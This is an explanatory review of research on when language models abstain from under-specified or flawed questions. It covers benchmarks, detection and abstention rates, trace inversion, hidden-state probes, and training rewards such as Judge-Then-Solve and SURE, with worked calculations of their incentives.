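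Even a very simple under-specified question can produce a long chain of thought. When asked "What is the value of a?" with no other information, DeepSeek-R1 wrote thousands of tokens over several minutes before answering 2.

On complete grade-school problems, DeepSeek-R1 used "perhaps", "maybe" or "might" about 4 times per reply, compared with about 45 times when a number was missing. "Alternatively" rose from 1.7 to 16.9 uses and "but" from 7.3 to 49.4. The replies were less than three times as long, so the hedging grew much faster than the text. In an example from s1.1, the output returns to the question, lists related facts, tries an assumption, expresses doubt about the reasoning and checks it, then repeats these steps.

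Fan and colleagues also measured how similar the steps within a reply were to each other. For s1.1, the average similarity was 0.45 on complete problems and 0.50 on incomplete ones, where 1 would mean that all steps had the same meaning. They take the higher similarity as a sign of repetition. The word counts are better evidence, because the difference in similarity is small and the comparison covers only replies of more than 50 steps, which are unusually long for a complete grade-school problem.

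They suspect that the habit starts in reinforcement learning, where developers reward correct answers but do little to limit length, and then spreads when other models learn from the resulting chains of thought. A small experiment supports the second part. They trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on just 50 of DeepSeek-R1's replies to formulas with unassigned letters. The model then wrote longer replies to grade-school problems, especially when a number was missing, and abstained less often. The experiment shows that a model can easily pick up the habit, but not where DeepSeek-R1 got it.

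### Model size and reasoning training

s1.1 is Qwen2.5 32B Instruct with further training to reason at length. Comparing these two models isolates the effect of reasoning training better than comparing GPT-4o with DeepSeek-R1, which also differ in size, data and developer. On the incomplete grade-school problems, Qwen2.5 32B Instruct abstained 44% of the time and s1.1 only 16%.

Kirichenko and colleagues made such comparisons across many kinds of question with AbstentionBench, which has 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions that call for abstention and many that do not. They tested 20 models, again from 2024 and early 2025. Their main measure is recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which a model abstained. They also measured precision, the share of a model's abstentions that were appropriate, which was generally high. Over-abstention was therefore a much smaller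 problem for these models than answering when they should have abstained.

Recall varied between datasets, from nearly perfect on a set of questions that nobody can answer to close to zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions with patient details withheld. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 32B did best on average, but no model did best on every dataset. For example, o1 beat GPT-4o on some questions with false premises, but not overall.

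Kirichenko and colleagues compared versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters and found that mean recall over 20 datasets hardly changed with size. Opposite trends in individual datasets can cancel out in such an average, though. On grade-school problems with their context removed, models that answered the complete versions more accurately also tended to abstain more on the incomplete ones, but on questions whose answers had changed since the models' training, the more accurate models tended to abstain less.

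Reasoning training made models abstain less. Kirichenko and colleagues compared s1.1 and DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 70B with the ordinary models they were trained from. Abstention fell by 24% on average, and it fell even on mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training concentrates on. Both models answered the complete questions more accurately than before, so the drop was not simply a sign that the training had failed.

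The researchers tested Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy after each training stage, to find which stages make abstention worse. The first two stages, which use example replies and then people's preferences, improved abstention on most kinds of question, but not on those with missing context, where the first stage caused a sharp drop. The last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, reduced abstention again.

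Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the examples used in the first stage rarely include requests with missing context. A model that sees thousands of word problems, all with answers, has no chance to learn that some can't be answered. They offer a similar explanation for the last stage, which rewards correct final answers. Both explanations are plausible, but Kirichenko and colleagues did not test either by changing the training data.

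They also varied how long s1.1 could reason, forcing a final answer after a limit of between 512 and 4,096 tokens. With longer limits, accuracy on complete problems rose, but abstention stayed flat on the incomplete grade-school problems and fell on UMWP, the set of word problems that human annotators had made unanswerable. DeepSeek-R1 Distill showed the same trend, while a similar experiment with o1's reasoning setting gave mixed results.

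Shorter reasoning limits did not reduce abstention in this experiment, which suggests that AbstentionBench's usual limit does not explain the result of the main comparison. The benchmark normally forces a final answer after about 4,000 tokens of reasoning. This might have cut s1.1 off before it could decide to abstain, since the model wrote more than 5,000 tokens on average when Fan and colleagues gave it incomplete problems.

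### Three rates

A low abstention rate can mean that a model did not detect that something was missing, or that it detected this and answered anyway. Gu and colleagues distinguish these cases using three rates, all measured on under-specified questions.

The detection rate is the share of questions on which the model's reasoning recognises that something is missing or ambiguous. The overall abstention rate is the share on which its final answer abstains. Abstention at detection is the share of detected cases in which it also abstains:

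abstention at detection = (cases detected and abstained) / (cases detected)

In practice, Gu and colleagues divide the overall abstention rate by the detection rate. This gives the right result only if a model never abstains without detecting a gap. If some abstentions came without detection, the ratio would be too high. Five annotators therefore checked 200 abstaining replies, and every one identified the missing condition. With that assumption,

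overall abstention rate = detection rate × abstention at detection.

They measured the three rates for two reasoning models before training them further. The questions came from Fan and colleagues' problems and from four parts of AbstentionBench, covering history, mathematics, graduate-level science and medicine. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B detected 45.3% of the gaps and abstained on 18.6% of the questions, so its abstention at detection was 41.1%. The newer Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, from July 2025, detected 52.9% and abstained on 21.1%, so its abstention at detection was 40.0%. Both models answered every complete question, and got 91.8% and 97.5% of them right, respectively.

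The next table shows these rates as counts per 1,000 under-specified questions, first with an ordinary prompt and then with one that tells the model to check whether it has all the necessary information and to say so if any is missing.

| Model and prompt | Detected, abstained | Detected, answered anyway | Not detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 14B, ordinary prompt | 186 | 267 | 547 |
| Qwen3 30B, ordinary prompt | 211 | 318 | 471 |
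| DeepSeek 14B, told to check | 527 | 38 | 435 |
| Qwen3 30B, told to check | 658 | 70 | 272 |

Gu and colleagues focus on cases where a model detected a gap and answered anyway. With the ordinary prompt, however, cases where the model didn't detect the gap are more common, making up 547 of the DeepSeek model's 814 failures (67%) and 471 of Qwen's 789 (60%). If both models had abstained whenever they detected a gap, they would still have answered about half of the questions.

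The instruction to check was better at preventing models from answering despite a detected gap than at helping them detect gaps. It removed 86% of the cases in which the DeepSeek model detected a gap but answered anyway, and 20% of the cases in which it missed the gap. For Qwen, the reductions were 78% and 42%. Since one added instruction can make a model abstain, failing to act on a detected gap seems to be mostly a matter of default behavior, while failing to detect one is harder to change with an instruction.

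With the instruction, the share of complete questions that the models answered correctly fell from 91.8% to 89.1% for DeepSeek and from 97.5% to 94.0% for Qwen. Part of this drop may have occurred because the prompt also asked for answers in as few tokens as possible.

Kirichenko and colleagues got a similar result with a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's question) describing situations in which the model should not answer directly. The prompt raised abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models without much loss of precision. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that such a prompt fixes the underlying weakness in reasoning about uncertainty, and the undetected cases in Gu and colleagues' results give some support to that view.

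### How much a doubt is worth

Fan and colleagues' figures suggest a different balance between failing to notice that a question is incomplete and failing to abstain after noticing. On the incomplete grade-school problems, four reasoning models expressed doubt in between 83.3% and 100% of their chains of thought. The doubt came early, on average in the second paragraph for DeepSeek-R1 and by the fourth for the DeepSeek model based on Qwen 32B. Almost all of DeepSeek-R1's failures to abstain occurred despite this doubt. It expressed doubt on 95.5% of the problems but abstained on only 16.5%, so it expressed doubt and still failed to abstain on at least 79%.

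Some of the difference comes from the questions, because a missing number in a short arithmetic problem is easier to spot than a missing symptom in a medical case or a missing passage in a history question. The models also differ in size. DeepSeek-R1 is much larger than the 14-billion-parameter model that Gu and colleagues trained further.

The criterion for detection matters at least as much. Fan and colleagues required only one paragraph expressing doubt anywhere in the reasoning chain, while Gu and colleagues used a judge to decide whether the model had detected the missing conditions. Longer chains are more likely to meet the first criterion, and DeepSeek-R1's chains averaged 54 paragraphs on these problems.

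Some models also express doubt about answerable questions. When Kirichenko and colleagues gave their judge the chain of thought as well as the final answer, it found more expressions of uncertainty, but precision fell. It fell especially far for s1.1, which its developers designed to write "Wait" and criticise its own reasoning. The same model expressed doubt on 100% of Fan and colleagues' incomplete problems.

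A detection rate is hard to interpret without the rate of false alarms. Suppose a model expresses doubt on every incomplete problem and on 90% of complete ones. Its detection rate is 100%, but a user who sees it express doubt learns very little about whether anything is missing. If it expressed doubt on only 5% of complete problems, its doubt would be a strong reason to abstain.

Abstaining whenever a doubt arises could then do harm. If half the problems were complete and half incomplete, the first model would abstain on nearly all of them, and almost half of its abstentions would be mistakes. Models may sometimes fail to act on a doubt because they learned from training on answerable problems that their doubts are usually unfounded.

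### People and models on the same kinds of question

Tsvilodub and colleagues' experiment with volunteers also allows a comparison between people and models. The researchers recruited 126 people, of whom 83 passed the attention check. Each person answered six main questions, so the results are based on about 500 responses. Excluding a third of the participants probably made the remaining answers more careful on average.

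The volunteers took about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. This is consistent with people stopping once they notice that necessary information is missing, in which case an unanswerable question should take no longer than an answerable one. The mathematics problems took slightly longer when they were answerable. Hard answerable problems took longer than unanswerable ones, while an unanswerable problem took about the same time whether the original problem was easy or hard.

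They then tested reasoning models from six families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, on 500 questions from QuestBench and its source problems and 500 from AbstentionBench. In the prompt, they warned the models that information might be missing and told them to stop reasoning as soon as they found that it was. Every model was less accurate at abstaining than the people were, and less accurate at it than at answering.

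This comparison somewhat favors people. They chose between two labels after seeing examples, while the models had to write in their own words that a question was unanswerable, and a judge model then classified the reply. The researchers had also selected the 24 questions shown to people partly for sounding natural.

The comparison between reasoning models and ordinary versions of the same models does not have these problems. Overall, the ordinary versions were better at abstaining than at answering, although this held for only four of the six pairs. The gap between answering and abstaining was much larger in the reasoning versions. Kirichenko and colleagues had only two such pairs, so this comparison usefully confirms their finding with more models, most of them newer.

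The models' chains of thought were at least as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, with weak evidence that they were longer (a posterior probability of 85%). Four models that Tsvilodub and colleagues examined more closely averaged 1,261 tokens on unanswerable questions and 1,055 on answerable ones, or about a fifth more. This is far smaller than the two- to fourfold difference that Fan and colleagues found. The instruction to stop early and the wider range of questions may explain some of the gap between the two studies.

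Even so, the models kept reasoning after they had mentioned that information was missing. A judge model checked each chain of thought sentence by sentence and marked the first such mention, which came within roughly the first quarter of the chain. When another prompt called the task very important and asked for detailed reasoning, the models with 4 billion parameters added 293 tokens to their chains on unanswerable questions and 160 on answerable ones.

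People and models also seem to make different mistakes, though Tsvilodub and colleagues looked at only a limited number of them. Some participants who should have abstained relied on their own circumstances, such as by naming the prime minister of the country they lived in when the question did not specify one. Models were more likely to estimate a missing number, such as how many students a campus usually has. This difference matters for the user because a reader in the same country will often share the first assumption, while nobody can know that a particular campus has the usual number of students.

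The tested models with 4 billion parameters abstained less often on questions that were subjective or had a false premise than on other unanswerable questions, many of which lacked information. On AbstentionBench, before any further training, the rates were 46% and 69%.

### Flawed problems in research mathematics

Most of these tests use questions that researchers made flawed on purpose, but *SOOHAK* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses problems with accidental flaws. The researchers collected new mathematics problems from professors, doctoral students and olympiad medallists, and rejected some during quality control for being contradictory, lacking an assumption or having no unique answer. They used ninety-nine of the rejected problems to test whether models can recognise a flawed question.

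A model gets credit for one of these problems only if it identifies the flaw, so a numerical answer fails. Eleven models attempted each problem three times. The table shows how often they found the flaw and how they did on 340 sound problems at graduate or research level.

| Model | Flaw found, average of three attempts | Flaw found at least once | Sound problems solved, average |
|---|---|---|---|
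| GLM-5 | 49.5% | 73.7% | 9.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 43.8% | 60.6% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.1% | 50.5% | 15.7% |
| GPT-5 | 43.1% | 61.6% | 26.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.4% | 50.5% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 41.1% | 55.6% | 18.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 35.4% | 47.5% | 18.4% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 30.0% | 42.4% | 13.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27.6% | 35.4% | 5.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.6% | 33.3% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 2.7% | 5.1% | 8.0% |

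No model found the flaw in more than half of its attempts. Success at solving the sound problems did not reliably predict success at finding flaws. GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu, found the most flaws but solved fewer than a tenth of the sound problems. Gemini 3 Pro solved three times as many but found fewer flaws. Qwen3-235B solved nearly as many sound problems as GLM-5 but found almost no flaws.

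The middle column shows that a model can miss a flaw in one attempt and find it in another. GLM-5 found a flaw at least once in 73.7% of the problems, and on those problems it succeeded in about two out of three attempts (49.5 / 73.7 = 0.67). A user who asks only once may therefore not hear about a flaw that the model can find. Asking several times would reveal more flaws, but it might also produce more false alarms about sound problems.

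The test for flaws does not directly penalise calling a sound problem flawed, so a model that called every problem flawed would score 100%. GLM-5 was not doing that, since it solved 63% of an easier set of 702 sound problems. It may still reject more sound problems than its competitors.

With only 99 problems, a score near 43% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the order of the five models between 41% and 44% means little. Most of the models date from 2025 and several now have successors, so the scores do not describe the newest systems. Comparing these scores with the 47% that GPT-4o scored on incomplete grade-school problems also does not show a trend, because finding a gap in research mathematics is much harder.

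Gu and colleagues report a similar range on easier questions. The open and closed models they call frontier models answered most solvable questions correctly but abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of the under-specified ones. The 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's rate was also 18.6%, so the group may include models much weaker than the best available in 2026.

### Answering a different question

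Cases in which a model never mentions the missing information need another explanation. In *Answering the Wrong Question*, Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues (2026) propose that the model has answered a slightly different question from the one the user asked. If James's problem omits the length of a sprint and the model answers 540 metres, the arithmetic is right for 60-metre sprints, but the model has mistakenly substituted that problem for the user's.

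They turned this idea into a method called trace inversion. A model first answers the question and writes out its reasoning. It then receives only the reasoning and reconstructs the question that the reasoning most likely answers. Finally, the system compares the two questions and abstains if they differ too much. In the sprint example, the reconstructed question would probably mention 60-metre sprints, which the original did not.

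In that example, the original and reconstructed questions would be nearly identical in wording and topic, so a measure of general similarity could easily miss the added number. Gourabathina and colleagues combine such a measure with two others by majority vote. In one, a language model judges whether the questions have the same intent, framing and context. In the other, a model trained to detect unsupported statements checks whether the original question supports everything in the reconstructed one.

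The evaluation compared trace inversion with five other ways of deciding when to abstain, using four models and nine datasets. The other methods included using the model's probabilities, asking the model how confident it was, and having other models challenge its answer. Trace inversion made the most accurate decisions in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and dataset, with an average improvement of 8.7% over the best competing method.

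Most of the datasets contain only questions that have answers. On these, the right decision is to abstain when the model would otherwise answer incorrectly, so a good score does not show that a method recognises under-specified questions. Three datasets include unanswerable questions. On one of them, UMWP, which contains unanswerable word problems and their answerable counterparts, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b correctly decided whether to answer 77.8% of the time with trace inversion and 61.4% with the best competing method. For Microsoft's phi-4, the figures were 75.7% and 51.6%.

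These results show that the method is useful, but they are weaker evidence for the explanation behind it. Any muddled chain of thought will be hard to turn back into the original question, whether or not the model was answering a different question. A chain of thought is also an imperfect record of how a model reached its answer. Gourabathina and colleagues cite studies in which the written reasoning did not match the model's internal workings.

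An example from Gu and colleagues fits the explanation well. A question asks how likely it is that three points will all be less than one radius of a circle apart, but omits how anyone chooses the points or measures the distances. Suppose the points are random positions on the circumference. Two of them are close enough if the angle between them, seen from the centre, is below some limit a. The probability that all three pairs are close enough is then

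3a²/(2π)².

Measuring distance in a straight line gives a = π/3 and a probability of 1/12, or about 0.083. Measuring it along the circumference gives a = 1 and a probability of 3/(4π²), or about 0.076. Points scattered over the inside of the circle would give a third answer.

Before training their model, Gu and colleagues found that it assumed the standard version of the problem and went straight into the calculation. They measured its uncertainty about each next token using entropy, which is 0 when one token is certain and rises as the probabilities spread over more tokens. The average was 0.26, and only 8.3% of tokens exceeded 1, which is roughly the entropy of a choice between three equally likely options. They suggest that the model had seen many similar contest problems and confidently supplied their usual conditions. A method that flags errors only when the model is uncertain would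 probably miss this kind.

A model can also substitute a question and fail to act on a doubt in the same reply. DeepSeek-R1 noted that the discount on Kyle's book was missing, then assumed one and so answered a different question. The two explanations differ most in how the error could be prevented. If the model notes the gap in its chain of thought, making it act on that note is enough. Otherwise, the conditions the model used have to be compared with those the user gave.

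### Signals in hidden states

A model's hidden states, its internal numerical representations, may carry information about answerability that does not appear in its output. Researchers can test this by training a linear probe, which uses a weighted sum of the numbers in these states to predict whether a question is answerable. If the probe succeeds on new questions, the hidden states contain this information, but the model may not use it when choosing a reply.

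Liu and colleagues, who also scored models' reasons for abstaining on SUM, used such a probe after each segment of reasoning to estimate the probability that the question is unanswerable. When the estimate passes a threshold, their system stops the reasoning and adds an instruction to make no unstated assumptions and to abstain.

Tsvilodub and colleagues tried this method on Qwen3-4B-Thinking. They trained the probes on 2,000 questions and tested the system on 1,000 others. The model's abstention accuracy was 79.4% with only the prompt that warned of missing information and 79.2% with the probe. The probe-based system also abstained on a third of the answerable questions.

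The probe may have added nothing because the prompt had already led the model to abstain wherever the signal was clear. The failures a probe can correct are mostly cases where the model detects a gap but answers anyway, and a similar prompt removed most of these in Gu and colleagues' results. A probe might help more in a system without such a prompt. The test also used only one small model, and its questions covered several reasons for abstaining, from missing numbers to false premises. One formula may not detect all of them equally well, and a different threshold would have reduced mistaken abstentions but missed more gaps.

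## Training models to abstain

Reinforcement learning on problems that all have answers gives a model no incentive to abstain. The reward is usually the same 1-or-0 score that most benchmarks use, which gives 0 for "I don't know". Training makes higher-scoring replies more likely and the others less likely.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for this training, compares several replies to the same problem. As Tsvilodub and colleagues describe it, a reply with reward R gets the advantage (R − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Suppose a model writes eight replies to a solvable problem: five are right, two are wrong and one abstains. If a right reply earns 1 and any other reply earns 0, the mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. Each right reply then has an advantage of about 0.77, while the wrong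 replies and the abstention each have about −1.29. Training therefore discourages abstaining as much as answering wrongly, and over thousands of such problems, a model can learn to guess whenever it is unsure.

### The hallucination tax

Song and colleagues call the resulting loss of abstention the hallucination tax. They trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition problems, with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct abstained on 30% of the unanswerable problems in UMWP before this training and on 8% afterward. Abstention fell in every model on all three test sets, and Song and colleagues report that the largest falls were more than 80%. The models were already poor at abstaining before training, with average rates no higher than about 20%.

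As a remedy, they replaced part of the training set with problems from SUM, their collection of unanswerable problems, and gave a reward of 1 for answering "I don't know" to these problems. The table compares ordinary training with training in which 10% of the problems were unanswerable. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Abstained, UMWP | Abstained, SelfAware | Abstained, SUM | Right, grade-school problems | Right, 2023 competition |
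|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 → 81 | 1 → 94 | 1 → 73 | 90 → 88 | 55 → 47 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 8 → 85 | 9 → 99 | 2 → 90 | 90 → 85 | 57 → 50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0 → 79 | 1 → 70 | 0 → 75 | 83 → 79 | 15 → 12 |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 0 → 4 | 16 → 35 | 0 → 1 | 80 → 80 | 57 → 47 |

Three of the models learned to abstain on most unanswerable problems, while the smallest hardly changed. Accuracy on answerable problems usually fell by less than five points. The losses on the 2023 competition were larger, but it has only 40 problems, so eight points is about three problems.

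The high abstention rates on SelfAware, a set of factual questions, are weak evidence for Song and colleagues' conclusion that the models learned to recognise the limits of their own knowledge. Song and colleagues used only the dataset's unanswerable questions, so a model that had learned to reply "I don't know" to every factual question would have scored 100%. Their reward also gives nothing for abstaining on an answerable problem that is too hard for the model, so it doesn't directly train a model to recognise such limits.

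They also varied the share of unanswerable problems, and a short calculation helps explain the results. Suppose a model cannot tell answerable problems from unanswerable ones, a share p of the problems is answerable, and the model solves those with probability r. Its average reward is pr if it answers and 1 − p if it abstains, so abstaining is better when r is below (1 − p)/p.

| Share of unanswerable problems | Abstaining pays if r is below |
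|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.11 |
| 30% | 0.43 |
| 50% | 1 |

If half the training problems were unanswerable, a model that couldn't tell them from answerable ones would do best by never answering. Real models can partly tell them apart, but training still favors abstaining when they are unsure. Qwen2.5 7B abstained on less than 20% of unanswerable problems when they made up 1% of the training set, about 80% when they made up 10%, and about 95% when they made up 30% or more. Its accuracy on answerable problems fell from about 55% with no unanswerable problems in training to 45% when they made up half the set. Llama's accuracy fell from 36% to 25%, while Qwen2.5 7B Instruct's stayed between 50% and 53%. The smallest model didn't abstain often until unanswerable problems made up 30% of the training set.

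### Judge-Then-Solve

Gu and colleagues developed Judge-Then-Solve to stop models from answering a question after detecting that it lacks necessary information. The method makes the model judge whether a question is answerable before trying to solve it. At the start of its chain of thought, the model lists what the question gives and what it asks for, checks whether anything necessary is missing, and concludes either "answerable" or "unanswerable".

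In the problem about Jenny's pizza, the model cannot convert the fractions she gave away into slices without the total number of slices, so it concludes "unanswerable". It must then end its chain of thought and tell the user what is missing. If it concludes that a problem is "answerable", it goes on to solve it. In another example, Anna has $16, spends $4, buys two books at the same price and has $2 left, so each book costs $5.

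Training begins with a supervised warm-up, in which the model learns to imitate 1,091 replies in this format. GPT-5.2 wrote the replies after being told whether each question was answerable and, if so, the answer. The warm-up alone made the models too cautious. After it, the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answered 88.9% of the answerable questions and Qwen3-30B answered 76.8%, although both had answered all of them before.

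Reinforcement learning with GRPO follows, using the sum of four rewards:

- The format reward is 1 if the verdict has the required form and the chain of thought stops or continues as the verdict requires.
- The consistency reward is 1 if the model abstains after "unanswerable" or gives any answer, right or wrong, after "answerable".
- The task reward for an under-specified question is 1 for abstaining and 0 for answering. For an answerable question, it is 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for abstaining. It counts only if the reply has earned both of the previous rewards.
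- The length reward adjusts the total by at most 0.1, and only for failures. It favours shorter replies among those that answer an under-specified question, and longer ones among those that fail on an answerable question.

The next table adds up the first three rewards for replies in the right format.

| Reply | Answerable question | Under-specified question |
|---|---|---|
| "Answerable", then a right answer | 3 | Not possible |
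| "Answerable", then a wrong or unsupported answer | 2 | 2 |
| "Unanswerable", then abstention | 1 | 3 |
| A verdict that the final reply contradicts | 1 | 1 |

A model that labels an under-specified question "unanswerable" and then answers it receives a reward of 1, which is less than it would receive for failing to recognize that the question is under-specified. This gives the model a strong incentive to abstain whenever it labels a question unanswerable.

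### What the task reward favours

A model can earn the format and consistency rewards whether it answers or abstains, so the choice depends mainly on the task reward. Let p now be the chance that a particular question is answerable, given everything the model can tell about it, and let r be the chance that the model solves it if so. Answering earns pr on average. Abstaining earns −1 with probability p and 1 with probability 1 − p, or 1 − 2p on average. Answering therefore pays when

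pr > 1 − 2p, which means p > 1/(2 + r).

For r = 0.9, the threshold is about 0.34. If a question is 60% likely to be under-specified, the expected reward is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for answering and 0.2 for abstaining, so the model should answer.

This is a surprising incentive for a method that Gu and colleagues recommend for medical questions. A model that invents a dose only forgoes the point it could have earned by abstaining, while a model that abstains unnecessarily loses a point. If answering an under-specified question carried a penalty of w, the threshold would rise to (1 + w)/(2 + r + w). The table compares Gu and colleagues' task reward with Song and colleagues' reward, which has no penalties, and with a version that has a penalty of 5.

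| Reward | Answering pays if p is above | With r = 0.9 | With r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | 1/(1 + r) | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Gu and colleagues | 1/(2 + r) | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Gu and colleagues, with w = 5 | 6/(7 + r) | 0.76 | 0.80 |

The differences between the three rewards matter only when the model is unsure whether a question is answerable. A model that could always tell would do best under all three by abstaining on every under-specified question and answering the rest.

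### Results of Judge-Then-Solve

Gu and colleagues compared their method with the untrained models, the prompt to check for missing information, and plain reinforcement learning, which uses the task reward without the verdict or the warm-up. The table shows results on under-specified questions.

| Model and method | Detection rate | Overall abstention rate | Abstention at detection | Average tokens |
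|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 14B, untrained | 45.3% | 18.6% | 41.1% | 2,606 |
| DeepSeek 14B, prompt | 56.5% | 52.7% | 93.3% | 715 |
| DeepSeek 14B, plain reinforcement learning | 64.7% | 52.7% | 81.4% | 1,765 |
| DeepSeek 14B, Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 99.8% | 349 |
| Qwen3 30B, untrained | 52.9% | 21.1% | 40.0% | 2,839 |
| Qwen3 30B, prompt | 72.8% | 65.8% | 90.4% | 960 |
| Qwen3 30B, plain reinforcement learning | 69.4% | 63.6% | 91.7% | 1,200 |
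| Qwen3 30B, Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9% | 72.4% | 99.3% | 343 |

(The paper's text gives 77.8% for Qwen's detection rate after plain reinforcement learning, but only 69.4% fits the other two rates.)

The prompt, which required no training, did about as well as plain reinforcement learning. Judge-Then-Solve did better than both, but for different reasons in the two models. The DeepSeek model became much better at detecting gaps. Qwen detected no more gaps than it did with the prompt, so its higher abstention rate came from abstaining more often when it detected one.

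The format helps explain why abstention at detection is close to 100%, since it leaves a model little room to answer after writing "unanswerable". The overall abstention rate is a better measure, and Qwen still answered more than a quarter of the under-specified questions.

Removing parts of the method shows a similar difference between the models. With the warm-up, reinforcement learning and length reward but no verdict, the overall abstention rate was 61.1% for DeepSeek and 69.2% for Qwen. With the verdict but no length reward, the rates were 79.7% and 67.7%. The verdict therefore helped DeepSeek greatly, but its benefit for Qwen is uncertain. Gu and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so a difference of three or four points could be due to chance in training. They repeated the evaluation with three random seeds, but this does not measure variation between training runs.

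Gu and colleagues also measured entropy again after training. On the question about three points and a circle, plain reinforcement learning lowered the average from 0.26 to 0.23, and the model still answered. After Judge-Then-Solve, the average was 0.67, and the model abstained. They conclude that their method preserves uncertainty about missing conditions. But entropy may have been higher because the model discussed what was missing instead of calculating, and the next word in a discussion may be harder to predict than the next step of a familiar calculation.

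### The cost on answerable questions

After Judge-Then-Solve, the DeepSeek model declined 7.6% of the answerable questions and Qwen declined 5.3%. Correctness fell from 91.8% to 86.8% for DeepSeek and from 97.5% to 93.4% for Qwen.

The real losses are probably larger, because these figures seem to leave out the questions that the models did not answer. Gu and colleagues write that they judged correctness after excluding abstentions. After the warm-up alone, Qwen's correctness was 89.0% although it answered only 76.8% of the questions, which would be impossible if both were shares of the same total. If correctness is a share of the questions answered, the DeepSeek model got about 0.924 × 0.868 = 80% of all answerable questions right, and Qwen got about 88%. The losses would then be about 12 points for DeepSeek and 9 for Qwen, instead of 5 and 4.

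The warm-up is a more likely cause of this caution than the task reward, which favours answering in doubtful cases. After plain reinforcement learning, both models answered at least 99% of the answerable questions. The reinforcement learning that followed the warm-up seems to have undone only part of its effect.

Training on under-specified questions does not have to make a model worse at hard problems. Gu and colleagues gave 450 competition problems to the models trained with plain reinforcement learning and counted a problem as solved if any of eight attempts was right. Qwen solved two more than before training and DeepSeek five more, which is practically no change. Unproductive hesitation, as assessed by a judge model, fell by 40% in Qwen's chains of thought and 28% in DeepSeek's. Gu and colleagues did not report this test for Judge-Then-Solve.

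### Rewarding a model for stopping

Tsvilodub and colleagues started from their finding that models often mention a gap early and then keep reasoning. Their reward, called SURE (sufficiency-aware reasoning efficiency), penalises the reasoning that follows the first mention:

R = 0.5 + 0.5 × acc − 0.5 × (n − k)/n

Here acc is 1 if the model answers correctly or abstains when it should, and 0 otherwise. The chain of thought has n sentences, and sentence k is the first that mentions missing information. A judge model finds that sentence, searching only the first 1,000 tokens to save computation. If it finds no such sentence, the penalty is zero.

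The table applies the formula to an under-specified question.

| Chain of thought and reply | Reward |
|---|---|
| Mentions the gap in sentence 10, stops and abstains | 1 |
| Mentions the gap in sentence 10, writes 30 more sentences and abstains | 0.625 |
| Never mentions the gap and invents an answer | 0.5 |
| Mentions the gap in sentence 10, writes 30 more sentences and invents an answer | 0.125 |

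As written, the formula also applies to answerable questions, where it can discourage useful rechecking. A model that wrongly suspects in sentence 5 that information is missing, rereads the question and reaches the right answer in sentence 40 scores about 0.56. It would have scored 0.5 by abstaining immediately, so it gains little by checking.

A model could also reduce the penalty by mentioning the gap later instead of stopping sooner. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that the models did not do this: their chains became shorter, while the first mention of the gap stayed in about the same place in the 4-billion-parameter models and came earlier in the 8-billion-parameter model.

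They compared SURE with two simpler rewards, one that uses only accuracy and one that subtracts a small amount for every token above a minimum length. The table gives AbstentionBench results averaged over the three 4-billion-parameter models. It also gives the average chain-of-thought length on unanswerable questions for all four models. "Subjective or false" means the question is subjective or has a false premise.

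| Training reward | Abstained, subjective or false | Abstained, other | Right, subjective or false | Right, other | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 69% | 64% | 72% | 1,261 |
| SURE | 61% | 77% | 66% | 72% | 591 |
| Accuracy only | 73% | 85% | 56% | 69% | 1,170 |
| Accuracy and length | 73% | 84% | 57% | 64% | 243 |

All three rewards increased abstention. SURE increased it least, but accuracy on answerable questions did not fall and the chains of thought were less than half as long. Across all four models and both benchmarks, Tsvilodub and colleagues report that abstention rose by an average of 17.5 percentage points (14.7% in their abstract). Answering accuracy fell by 3 points with SURE, 2 with the accuracy-only reward and 9 with the length penalty.

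The accuracy-only reward is the most informative comparison because it amounts to SURE without the penalty for extra reasoning. On grade-school problems, it led to at least as much abstention as SURE in three of the four models and more right answers in all four. Most of the improvement in abstention therefore seems to come from training on under-specified questions and rewarding abstention on them, while SURE mainly saves computation. Tsvilodub and colleagues also write that changing the weight on accuracy had little effect, but give no figures.

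SURE shortened the chains, but the models could still reason at length. When a prompt described the task as very important, the SURE models added 354 tokens on unanswerable questions, compared with 103 for models trained with the length penalty.

### Intervening without retraining

The probe that Liu and colleagues built takes less compute than training, since it leaves the model unchanged. In their own tests, it raised abstention on SUM from 37% to 74% for the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and from 54% to 78% for Qwen3-14B. Accuracy on answerable problems fell by 2.5 and 1.5 points, respectively. Abstention rose less on UMWP, by about 10 points for each model. The researchers had trained the probe on SUM problems, and the models already abstained more often on UMWP without it.

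The instruction that the system adds during reasoning matters more than stopping early. With the full method, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model abstained on 61% of SUM's unanswerable problems. Without the instruction, it abstained on 26%, and it invented answers more often than it did with no intervention.

SURE raised abstention accuracy on Qwen3-4B-Thinking from 79.4% to 83.4%, while Tsvilodub and colleagues found no gain from the probe on that model. SURE also led to less over-abstention than the probe, but the SURE model still declined 18.4% of the answerable questions.

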